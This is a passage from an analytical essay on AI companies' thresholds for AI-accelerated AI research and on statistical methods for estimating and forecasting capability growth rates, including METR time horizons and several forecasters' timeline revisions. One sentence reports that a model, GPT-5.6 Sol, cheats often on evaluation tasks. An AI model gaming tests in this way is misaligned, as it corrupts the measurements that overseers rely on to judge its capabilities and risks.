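| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Double | The rate expected without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended rate seen without it | Two years' progress in one |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Five times | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Several months" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | Not stated |

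All three thresholds apply only if AI contributed to the speed-up. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second trigger that doesn't depend on a growth rate. Anthropic's is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, and OpenAI's is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a doubling of the rate of progress on a log scale. In its example, more computing power and better algorithms each contribute a factor of 3 a year, so models effectively scale up 9-fold a year. Doubling that rate means scaling up 81-fold a year, or 6.3 doublings instead of 3.2. Anthropic (2026) explains that it added this definition in April because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean doubling the productivity of researchers.

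The baseline also changed during 2026. In February, the threshold was two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate within one year. By the end of April, Anthropic compared progress with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research. The July version adds a second comparison, with the fastest progress the company has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

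The July addition could make the threshold much harder to reach. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, twice the growth rate from before April 2024 is 3.8 doublings of the time horizon a year, and progress since then has almost reached that. Twice the rate since April 2024 is 7.4 doublings a year, or one every seven weeks. Which threshold applies depends on whether AI contributed significantly to progress after April 2024, which Anthropic judges for itself.

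OpenAI's threshold gives the step from its model o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks as an example of a fifth of the time such an improvement took in 2024, so a generation took about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that nobody can measure whether the threshold has been met, because OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, a way to compare releases, or "several months". The objection is fair, and Google DeepMind's wording is even vaguer. OpenAI may yet fix the problem, since it announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

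The post proposes that OpenAI stop development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. Applying that rule doesn't require a growth rate, but it does require a reliable measurement of the time horizon itself. Two working months are about 334 hours, far beyond what METR's task suite could measure reliably in May 2026. For a model that cheats as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether the measured time horizon comes close to the limit could depend entirely on how cheating is scored.

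### A common rule

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes one measurable rule intended to fit all three companies' wording. Under this rule, a model crosses the threshold when it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

To reconcile Anthropic's factor of 2 with OpenAI's factor of 5, they calculate how much progress each adds beyond the baseline. If r₀ is the baseline growth rate and progress runs at k times that rate for t years, then

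extra progress = (k − 1) × r₀ × t

For Anthropic, k is 2 and t is one year. For OpenAI, k is 5 and t is a quarter of a year, if "several months" means three. Both give r₀. With the example series as the baseline, Anthropic's threshold is 4 doublings in a year instead of 2, and OpenAI's is 2.5 doublings in three months instead of 0.5, so each requires two doublings more than the baseline.

The two thresholds are equivalent only in the total progress added. If progress ran at three times the baseline for a year, it would add twice as much as either threshold requires but would never trigger the common rule. Anterola and colleagues accept a demanding rule because they want a minimum to which every company has implicitly agreed, and any company may set a stricter one. But a slower, longer acceleration is at least as plausible as a fivefold burst and could shorten the time for preparation just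 as much.

The rule uses the ECI to measure progress, with a baseline slope fitted to each company's models. The company's recent rate of progress is the difference in score between its newest frontier model and one at least three months older, divided by the time between them. The company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times its baseline slope.

The baseline has to come from a fixed period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. If it moved forward with the data, a gradual acceleration would raise the baseline too and might never count as a break. Suppose the growth rate of the example series rises by half every year, from 2 doublings a year to 3, 4.5, 6.75 and 10.1. Growth is never more than 1.5 times as fast as in the year before, but by the fifth year it is five times as fast as in the first. The 2018–2024 period gives a more precise slope, but 2024 alone gives a somewhat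 higher one if progress had already sped up by then.

### The test on Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues tried the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from its system card, Anthropic's report on the model's capabilities and risks. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 152 only 61 days earlier, short of the three months the rule requires, so the comparison is with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 in November 2025. The gain of 16 points in 134 days equals 43.6 points a year.

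The baseline rate was 16.4 points a year, based on the rise from 122 for Claude 3 Opus to 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet over 357 days. Mythos Preview's rate was 2.66 times the baseline, well short of five times, which would have required a score of 175. The shorter comparison, with Opus 4.6, gives 53.9 points a year, or 3.29 times the baseline.

These rates are less certain than their decimals suggest, because each depends on only two scores. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a PDF and note that they are imprecise. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points, an assumed value, and the errors are independent. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of 2.8 points, and annualising multiplies it by 2.7 for the 134-day comparison and by 6 for the 61-day one:

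| Mythos Preview compared with | Rate (points a year) | Standard error | Multiple of baseline | 95% range of the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 134 days earlier | 43.6 | 8 | 2.66 | 1.6 to 4.5 |
| Opus 4.6, 61 days earlier | 53.9 | 17 | 3.29 | 1.2 to 6.3 |

The ranges in the last column also allow for error in the baseline, which is also a slope between two points. On these assumptions, the 134-day comparison rules out a fivefold acceleration but doesn't show whether the rate of progress had doubled. The 61-day comparison can't rule out a doubling or a fivefold acceleration. Fitting the baseline to all of Anthropic's models from the period, as the rule requires, would narrow the ranges a little. Even with a perfectly known baseline, the 61-day range would run from 1.3 to 5.3.

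The factor of five protects against false alarms. If progress stayed exactly at the baseline, a two-point slope over 90 days would reach twice the baseline about 10% of the time but almost never five times. However, the rule misses most smaller accelerations. If the true rate were three times the baseline, a 90-day slope would trigger the rule less than 5% of the time. A threshold of twice the baseline is workable only with a longer window. Over a full year, its false positive rate falls to about 0.6%.

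Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is backward-looking. The gain in a new model's score comes from work done before that model could help developers, so the model's own contribution appears only in its successors' scores. Companies could also postpone a crossing by delaying a release, because outsiders often know only the release date. Anterola and colleagues suggest external audits for that case.

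### Anthropic's own assessments

The scores come from section 2.3.6 of the Mythos Preview system card, where Anthropic examined its own trend using a version of the ECI with a different set of benchmarks, so they are not comparable with Epoch AI's public scores. A company that chooses the benchmarks can influence the measured slope, although Ho and colleagues found the slope fairly robust to that choice.

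Anthropic has not relied on the slope alone to decide whether a model crosses its research threshold. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gave two reasons for rating the risk as low: the model was still well below the ability of the company's human researchers, and its effect on the pace of internal research was "in line with current trends". METR's outside testing was consistent with that. Anthropic again found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 later that month.

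Under its policy, Anthropic compares progress with a fixed baseline, which is the progress it would expect without much help from AI. If AI has already steepened "current trends", a new model can match them exactly and still be part of an acceleration that counts under the policy.

METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is almost exactly the policy's factor of two, but its range extends well above and below that. METR also compared progress with the previous year, which is not quite the policy's baseline because AI may already have been helping by then. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR's assessment, and maintained that it had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, strongly disputes this. The measured rate can't settle the disagreement, much of which must depend on the policy's other condition, that AI plausibly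 caused the doubling.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

Progress can speed up for reasons other than automated research. A company may hire more people, buy more computing power or find a better training method. In 2024, progress sped up by nearly the factor of two used in Anthropic's safety rule, and the usual explanation is that people had learned to train reasoning models.

Anthropic's own example shows how much AI would have to contribute to double the overall rate of progress. Suppose computing power keeps growing 3-fold a year and AI doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year. Total progress then rises from 9-fold to 27-fold a year, which is only 1.5 times the baseline rate on a log scale. Doubling the overall rate, to 81-fold, would require algorithms to improve 27-fold a year, three times their old rate. The measured slope would be the same if computing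 power grew 27-fold a year while algorithms improved at their usual pace.

Records of what goes into the research can help tell them apart. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether the trend in spending on computing power bends upwards at the same time as progress, and whether models are improving unusually fast on tests of AI research skills. Outsiders rarely have the data for the first check.

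Companies have begun to publish measures of how much research AI does. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. Naam objects that the share rose but the rate at which it rose did not keep climbing, as a self-reinforcing acceleration would require.

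The objection is a good one, because AI can do a large share of the work and still speed up research only modestly. If AI did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed, AI would have to do 50% of the work. The real effect could be larger if AI also helps people with the work they still lead, or smaller if some of what Claude leads is extra work that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing. But six months is too short to show that the rate of progress will not climb. A model has to be trained before it can speed up work on the next one, so any feedback would take at least one model generation to appear in the scores.

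OpenAI's figure measures effort. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If an agent's day were worth a person's, OpenAI would have had 4.1 times the effort of its staff alone. That would not make progress 4.1 times as fast, since experiments still need computing power and additional effort may go into less promising ideas. Anthropic similarly warns in its policy that doubling the inputs to research need not double the rate of progress.

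In an essay of 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed the company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He can see data that outsiders can't, but his company would face stricter obligations if automation were the main cause. He also thinks that as early as 2027 AI may help to discover improvements in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model.

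Anterola and colleagues question whether the cause of faster progress should matter so much. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare for cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether people or machines produced it. For those dangers, a threshold on speed alone makes sense, and it avoids the need to identify the cause, which may never be possible from the data. The cause matters more for predicting what happens next, because a one-off rise in spending will eventually level off, while automated research could speed up further research.

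### False alarms and late alarms

How much evidence a company should require depends on what it will do when the alarm sounds. Let F be the cost of acting when nothing has changed and L the cost of failing to act when progress really has sped up. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of a real acceleration is above

F / (F + L)

If missing an acceleration is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability of an acceleration reaches 9%, but if the two are equally bad, it should wait for 50%. A positive result from Ho and colleagues' fast procedure puts the probability at 23%, as calculated earlier, so the company should act on that result in the first case but not in the second.

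Acting on a false alarm would do Anthropic relatively little harm. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company commits to pursue the goals in its public safety roadmap once its threshold is reached. These include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and an outside review of its risk reports. Most of this would be useful even if the rate of progress had not doubled, and Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April 2026. It could therefore reasonably act well before the evidence for a doubling is conclusive. The policy allows this because the company need only "observe or expect" double the rate. The policy also says that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible.

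A false alarm would hurt OpenAI more. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a Critical threshold needs sufficient safeguards even during development. Fortune (2026) describes this as a pledge to pause development until the company has better controls. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, and later acknowledged that this hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Safeguards also use compute for as long as they run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

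Anthropic argues that a pause by one company could increase the danger if competitors with weaker safeguards then took the lead. That risk raises F for a company acting alone and does not lower L. The argument supports rules that bind all developers, but it also suits a company that would rather not stop.

A late alarm does more harm when progress is faster. At OpenAI's example pace of one generation every four weeks, about three generations would pass in the three months needed to satisfy the common rule. If the example series ran at five times its normal rate, it would grow 5.7-fold in those months instead of 1.4-fold, and it would grow another 1.8-fold in each further month spent checking the result. The forum post on OpenAI's red line therefore calls the threshold too permissive. A shorter qualifying period would trigger the alarm sooner, but the alarm would then depend on the noisy slopes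 that made the 61-day comparison useless.

### Limits that do not need a growth rate

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. A few months of public scores could not have confirmed or refuted this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a model could develop its own successor without human involvement.

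Regulators could enforce a waiting period with a calendar. A 60-day wait would allow at most six fully automated generations a year and a 90-day wait at most four, so either would rule out generations four weeks apart. Anthropic has adopted, on a trial basis, a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on the next model's capabilities. That wait alone would still allow up to 26 generations a year. A waiting period also does not limit how much each generation improves, and regulators would have to decide how much human involvement exempts a project from the rule.

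Pachocki proposes a common ceiling on capability that developers would not exceed until they can monitor their models better. He suggests perplexity as one measure, which records how well a model predicts the next token of a text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. He expects new capabilities to appear somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know which ones.

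A ceiling would remove the need to prove that progress has sped up, but it depends on a measure that works across companies. Each developer tests on different data, and perplexity measured in the first stage of training doesn't reflect any capability added later. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. Developers would still have to estimate the growth rate to know when they will reach the ceiling and how long they have to build the monitoring it requires.

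## How to estimate the growth rate and forecast from it

To predict when AI models will reach a given ceiling, forecasters have to decide how much past data to use, because a short window is noisy and a long one includes outdated readings. Statisticians and economists have several ways to balance these problems, and we can use METR's record since March 2025 as a small test of them.

### Choosing a window after a breakpoint

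Suppose the growth rate of the example series changed exactly one year ago and the forecaster knows the date. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that adding some readings from before a break can give a better forecast than using only the readings since, because the reduction in random error can outweigh the bias. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007) call a window chosen this way a trade-off window.

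If the rate rose from 2 doublings a year to 3, a one-year window gives 3 on average, with a standard error of 0.70. Adding six months of older readings lowers the average estimate to 2.72 and the standard error to 0.40. The typical error combines the bias and the random error as √(0.28² + 0.40²), which is 0.49. The table gives this typical error, in doublings a year, for rises of different sizes:

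| Window | Rate now 2.5 | Rate now 3 | Rate now 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (no old readings) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 years | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1.04 |
| 4 years | 0.43 | 0.84 | 1.67 |
| Average of the four estimates | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The one-year window does no better than the window with six months of old readings, even when the rate has doubled. After a small change in the rate, the one-year window is the worst choice in the table.

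The best window depends on the size of the change, which the forecaster doesn't know. In models where each value depends on the one before, *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* finds that the direction of the change matters too. For a straight trend line, though, a slowdown would give the same errors as a speed-up of the same size.

One solution is to test each window on past data and keep the one that would have forecast best, much as Epoch AI did when it compared curves. But if the change was recent, there are few readings to score the forecasts against. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore also considered averaging the results from several windows, which requires no estimate of when the change happened. In the last row of the table, the average is never far from the best single window when the change is moderate, and it avoids the large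 errors of the four-year window when the change is large. Recent readings count for more in the average because they belong to all four windows, while the oldest belong to only one.

Averaging has a price if nothing has changed. The standard error of the average is then 0.30, three times that of the four-year window.

### Trends that adapt

A growth rate may also drift gradually, with no single date at which it changes. Holt's method, a standard forecasting technique, handles this by revising the trend a little after every reading. The forecaster keeps two numbers on the log scale, the current level L and the growth per step G. When a new reading x arrives, the calculation is

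e = x − (L + G)

new L = L + G + α × e

new G = G + γ × e

Here e is the difference between the reading and the forecast, and α and γ set how strongly the forecaster reacts to it. Suitable values of α and γ are those that would have produced the smallest forecast errors on past data.

The example series grows by a third of a doubling every two months. If the next reading is 1.5 times the forecast, e is 0.58. With α = 0.4 and γ = 0.08, G rises by 0.047 of a doubling. The annual growth rate then rises from 2 doublings to 2.28, and the doubling time falls from 6 months to 5.3.

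With these settings, the estimate has a standard error of 0.36 doublings a year when growth is steady, which is between the standard errors for a one-and-a-half-year window and a two-year window. If the true rate suddenly rose from 2 to 4 doublings a year, the estimate would average 2.7 after six months and 3.4 after a year. A larger γ would make the estimate catch up faster but also react more to noise. Choosing a window length involves the same trade-off, but here old readings lose their influence gradually instead of all at once.

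### Damped trends

Holt's method extends the latest growth rate indefinitely. Gardner and McKenzie (1985) modified it in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* so that the forecast growth shrinks by a constant factor λ at each step:

forecast k steps ahead = L + (λ + λ² + … + λᵏ) × G

With λ = 1 this is Holt's forecast, and with λ = 0 the forecast stays at the current level. Values just below 1 change short-range forecasts little but long-range forecasts a lot. At λ = 0.95 per two-month step, the forecast for the example series grows 3.2-fold in the first year instead of 4-fold, and 31-fold over five years instead of 1,024-fold. However far ahead it extends, it never exceeds 81 times the current level.

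Gardner and McKenzie tested the method on the 1,001 series from the first M competition, in which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues compared forecasting methods on common data. Damped trends were more accurate than straight ones, especially for long-range forecasts. A later paper, *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, reports good results in many other studies and cites a 2006 review that recommended the method for practical use. The paper also interprets λ as a measure of how persistent the trend is.

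The success of damping suggests caution about extending a recent growth rate for years, since part of any measured trend is noise and many real trends fade. But the evidence comes from a broad collection of series, and an exponential technology trend may be more persistent than most of them. Farmer and Lafond's undamped forecasts of technology costs became slightly too optimistic only beyond eleven years. Damping also allows only for a slowdown. Extending METR's long-run trend from early 2025 gave a forecast that was too low, and damping would have lowered it further.

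### Weighing a new estimate against earlier knowledge

A forecaster who has a long record and a surprising recent estimate can combine them by giving each a weight of one over its squared uncertainty. If earlier knowledge suggests a growth rate m with a standard deviation u, and the new data give g with a standard error v, then

combined rate = (m/u² + g/v²) / (1/u² + 1/v²)

and the combined uncertainty is 1/√(1/u² + 1/v²).

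Suppose the forecaster expects 2 doublings a year with a standard deviation of 0.5, which means being about 95% sure that the rate is between 1 and 3. A year of new readings then gives 4, with the standard error of 0.7 that a one-year window has in the example series. The weights are 1/0.25 = 4 and 1/0.49 = 2.04, so the combined rate is

(4 × 2 + 2.04 × 4) / 6.04 = 2.7

The combined estimate of the doubling time is 4.5 months, compared with 6 months from earlier knowledge alone and 3 months from the new data alone. Its uncertainty is 0.41 doublings a year, so the 95% range runs from 1.9 to 3.5 doublings a year, which corresponds to doubling times from 6.4 months down to 3.5 months.

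The result depends heavily on the standard deviation of 0.5 assigned to the old rate. Four years of steady readings would measure that rate to within 0.10, but a forecaster who used 0.10 would get a combined rate of 2.04 and almost ignore the new data. With a standard deviation of 1, the combined rate would be 3.3. The standard deviation has to cover both the error in measuring the old rate and the chance that the rate has changed since. For a long record, the chance of a change is usually much the larger part, and the record provides little evidence about it unless it contains earlier changes. The long record must also exclude the latest year, because otherwise that year is counted twice.

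The next release, two months later, should change this estimate only modestly. The forecaster expects the new model's score to miss the forecast, typically by a factor of 1.6, mostly because of noise. If the model scores exactly as forecast, the growth rate stays at 2.7 doublings a year and its uncertainty falls from 0.41 to 0.37. If it scores twice the forecast, the rate rises to 2.9 and the doubling time falls from 4.5 months to 4.1. If it scores half the forecast, the rate falls to 2.4 and the doubling time rises to 4.9 months.

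A second surprise can justify revising a forecast even if the first did not. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), the author was surprised by Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2. This was only a small reason to change the forecast, since some models are bound to be large jumps. The author revised it more when Claude Opus 4.6 also beat expectations.

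In the calculation above, a second release at twice its revised forecast would raise the rate by about as much as the first did, to 3.1. A forecaster who also considers a breakpoint possible could justify a larger increase, because two surprises in a row are much harder to explain as noise under the old rate. This argument is weaker if the surprises share a cause. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 come from the same developer, and METR tested both on the same tasks, so a quirk that favours one could favour the other.

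### METR's two trends of March 2025

METR had to choose between a long and a short window in its first paper on time horizons. Its early analysis covered nine models from 2023 and 2024, whose horizons doubled about every six months. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months, and METR concluded that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust. The researchers therefore extended the window back four more years by writing 66 very short tasks, on which even GPT-2 could score.

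The full record from 2019 gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% range of 171 to 249. Recent models alone gave 104 days, but there were only six of them. METR's central forecast for when models could do tasks that take a person a month was late 2029, with an 80% range from late 2028 to early 2031. Using only the 2024–2025 data moved the date about two and a half years earlier, to before the start of that range. The 80% range did not account for future changes in the growth rate, which METR counted among its main sources of uncertainty.

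The models released since then allow a backtest. The forecasts in the table start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when the paper appeared, and extend its horizon at each rate. The middle forecast combines the two rates with the weights from the previous example, which gives 2.3 doublings a year, or one every 157 days. The 2025 figures come from METR's older suite, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 minutes. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from the January 2026 suite, where it scored 60. All horizons are in hours:

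| Model | Measured | Doubling every 212 days | Every 157 days | Every 104 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 10.0 |

The long window's forecasts were too low every time, and by February 2026 they were low by a factor of almost four. The short window's forecasts were much closer. Even a more cautious estimate from the short window, a doubling every four months, would have forecast about 7 hours for Opus 4.6.

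The ranking was less clear before Opus 4.6. For the four models of 2025, the long-window forecasts were off by a factor of 1.54 on average, the short-window forecasts by 1.35 and the combined forecasts by 1.27. The model released on 19 November was much closer to the long-window forecast than to the short-window one, but Opus 4.5, released five days later, was closer to the short-window forecast. A backtest run between the two releases would have supported METR's preference for its full record.

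The result for Opus 4.6 holds despite most doubts about its measurement. Without the public tasks, its horizon was about 7 hours, which almost exactly matches the forecast from a four-month doubling time and is still more than twice the long-window forecast. METR also tried treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, in case the longest times were exaggerated, and this lowered the horizons of recent models by only 10 to 15%.

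The horizon at 80% success, which is further below the limit of the task suite, gives a similar answer. It was about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By April 2026 it would have reached about 56 minutes at the long-run rate, or 3.8 hours at the 104-day rate. Claude Mythos Preview, released that month, had a measured horizon of 3.1 hours.

### Why the short window did better

The most likely reason is that the growth rate really had changed a lot. The estimates from the two windows were 1.7 and 3.5 doublings a year, and the earlier table shows that a long window does badly after a change of that size. Most of METR's history came from before the change, and new data take a long time to outweigh it. According to the writer Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's results, the doubling time for the whole record fell only from 196 days in January to about 188 days after the models of spring 2026.

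METR also had a reason beyond the chart to expect faster growth. Developers had begun to train models specifically to carry out long sequences of actions, and METR judged in its 2025 paper that this would more likely than not raise the growth rate above that of 2019–2024. It also considered that the gains might be a one-off. A forecaster who took the argument for faster growth seriously could have chosen a standard deviation larger than 0.5 for the old rate. With a standard deviation of 1, the combined forecast for Opus 4.6 would have been about 7 hours.

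A short window would have given a poor forecast a year earlier on the same record. From the release of GPT-4 to that of GPT-4o in May 2024, the three record-setting models had horizons of 5.4, 8.5 and 9.2 minutes on the older suite, doubling only every 18 months. Extending that rate to February 2025 gives 13 minutes, while extending the average rate since GPT-2 gives about 21 minutes. Both are much too low, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved 56 minutes, but the longer window comes closer. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complains that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable. It concludes that the chart shows the trend over several years but not over shorter periods.

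The five rows of the 2025 backtest count as one success for a short window, not five independent ones, because every forecast starts from the same model, most of the tasks are the same, and all the rows reflect a single period of fast growth. The last row is also less certain because the suite changed. METR estimated both growth rates on the older tasks, and growth measured on the newer ones is faster. The comparison up to Opus 4.5 avoids this problem because the suite stayed the same, but it favours the short window by less. Together, the two periods support allowing for a change in growth rate, but give little support to a general rule that recent data are best.

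### The forecasters of 2026

Forecasters in 2026 also had to choose between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, started from the long-run trend but allowed for a possible speed-up, which raised its median forecast for the end of 2026 from somewhat under 20 hours to 24. It gave only a 20% chance of more than 40 hours, which would require growth from Opus 4.5 at about the previous year's pace, a doubling every four and a half months.

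When METR measured Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours in February, the researcher raised the end-of-year forecast to over 100 hours. The weighting rule would have supported a smaller increase. The original forecast implied a best horizon of about 7 hours in early February, so Opus 4.6 was 0.8 doublings above it. If all of that gain persisted and the growth rate rose by 0.2 doublings a year, the new end-of-year forecast would be about 46 hours.

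But the researcher had other evidence. AI agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months. Opus 4.6 had also solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The researcher warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite was unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not test the revised forecast.

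The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research, made a similar change. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland's from 5.5 to 4.5. Their estimated growth rates rose from 2.2 doublings a year to 3.0 and 2.7. They gave three reasons: METR's new suite showed a faster trend, new models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and they had studied the existing data further. Only the new models were evidence of AI progress since the previous forecast.

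Their forecasts for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, also moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median moved partly because of the doubling time and partly because he reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That reduction removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

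These revisions reversed earlier ones. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic had moved their forecasts later during 2025. A reversal is not in itself a mistake, because a forecaster who uses all the available evidence can't know which way the next revision will go. Forecasters who can tell that they will soon expect faster progress should change their forecast now. The post makes the same point.

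By August, the group no longer relied on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They argued that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, while the required uplift is easier to estimate. In their simplest model, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of spring 2028.

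The new measure, uplift minus 1, solves one problem but makes the growth rate harder to estimate. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters corrected this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues. The caution is reasonable because subtracting 1 makes the doubling time extremely sensitive to errors in the starting value. If the true uplift at the start had been 1.5, the uncorrected doubling time would have been 2.7 months instead of 2, and if it had been 1.1, the doubling time would have been 1.4 months.

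The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave roughly the same date for an Automated Coder. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for all three, and the forecasters acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

A calculated range covers only the errors that the forecaster thought to include. Lifland and Halstead both widened or delayed their forecasts to allow for errors in the model itself. Halstead lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. When an earlier model gave December 2028 for a related milestone, Lifland made a similar allowance and chose 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

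Larger panels expected much slower growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked people to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published the figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the public's median forecast and close to the other two with more than seven months of the year left.

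Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December requires a doubling every seven months, the same rate as METR's long-run trend. The institute does not say that the experts extrapolated that trend, but extrapolating it would have given their median. A doubling every four months would have led to more than 6 hours.

For later years, the experts' answers imply a strongly damped trend. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. To grow from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, the horizon would need to double only every two and a half to three years. The two medians come from separate questions and may not describe any one person's view, but they are hard to reconcile with steady exponential growth.

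The panel had already underestimated progress in coding. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best accuracy on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute had found similar underestimates for three older benchmarks. Repeated underestimates are a reason to correct the next forecast upwards, but all these cases come from a period of fast AI progress, so they don't show how the same forecasters would do in a slowdown.

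### What to publish with a growth rate

One of the main contributors to METR's first paper on time horizons wrote in January 2026 that many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026). Analysts can fix much of this problem by changing how they report a growth rate. A doubling time alone doesn't show the choices behind it, so readers also need the window, the reason for its start date, and the estimates from neighbouring windows. They need a range calculated in doublings a year, and a statement of whether it allows for errors that persist from one reading to the next. For AI, they also need the number of models, the rule for selecting them, the version of the task suite, and the result without the newest model.

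METR could have reported its short-window estimate of March 2025 this way: "Six models released since the start of 2024 give 3.5 doublings a year, or one every 104 days. The full record since 2019 gives 1.7 a year. We chose 2024 because developers were changing how they train models, but we had already noticed the faster growth." Most of this information was in the paper, but anyone who quoted only the doubling time left it out.

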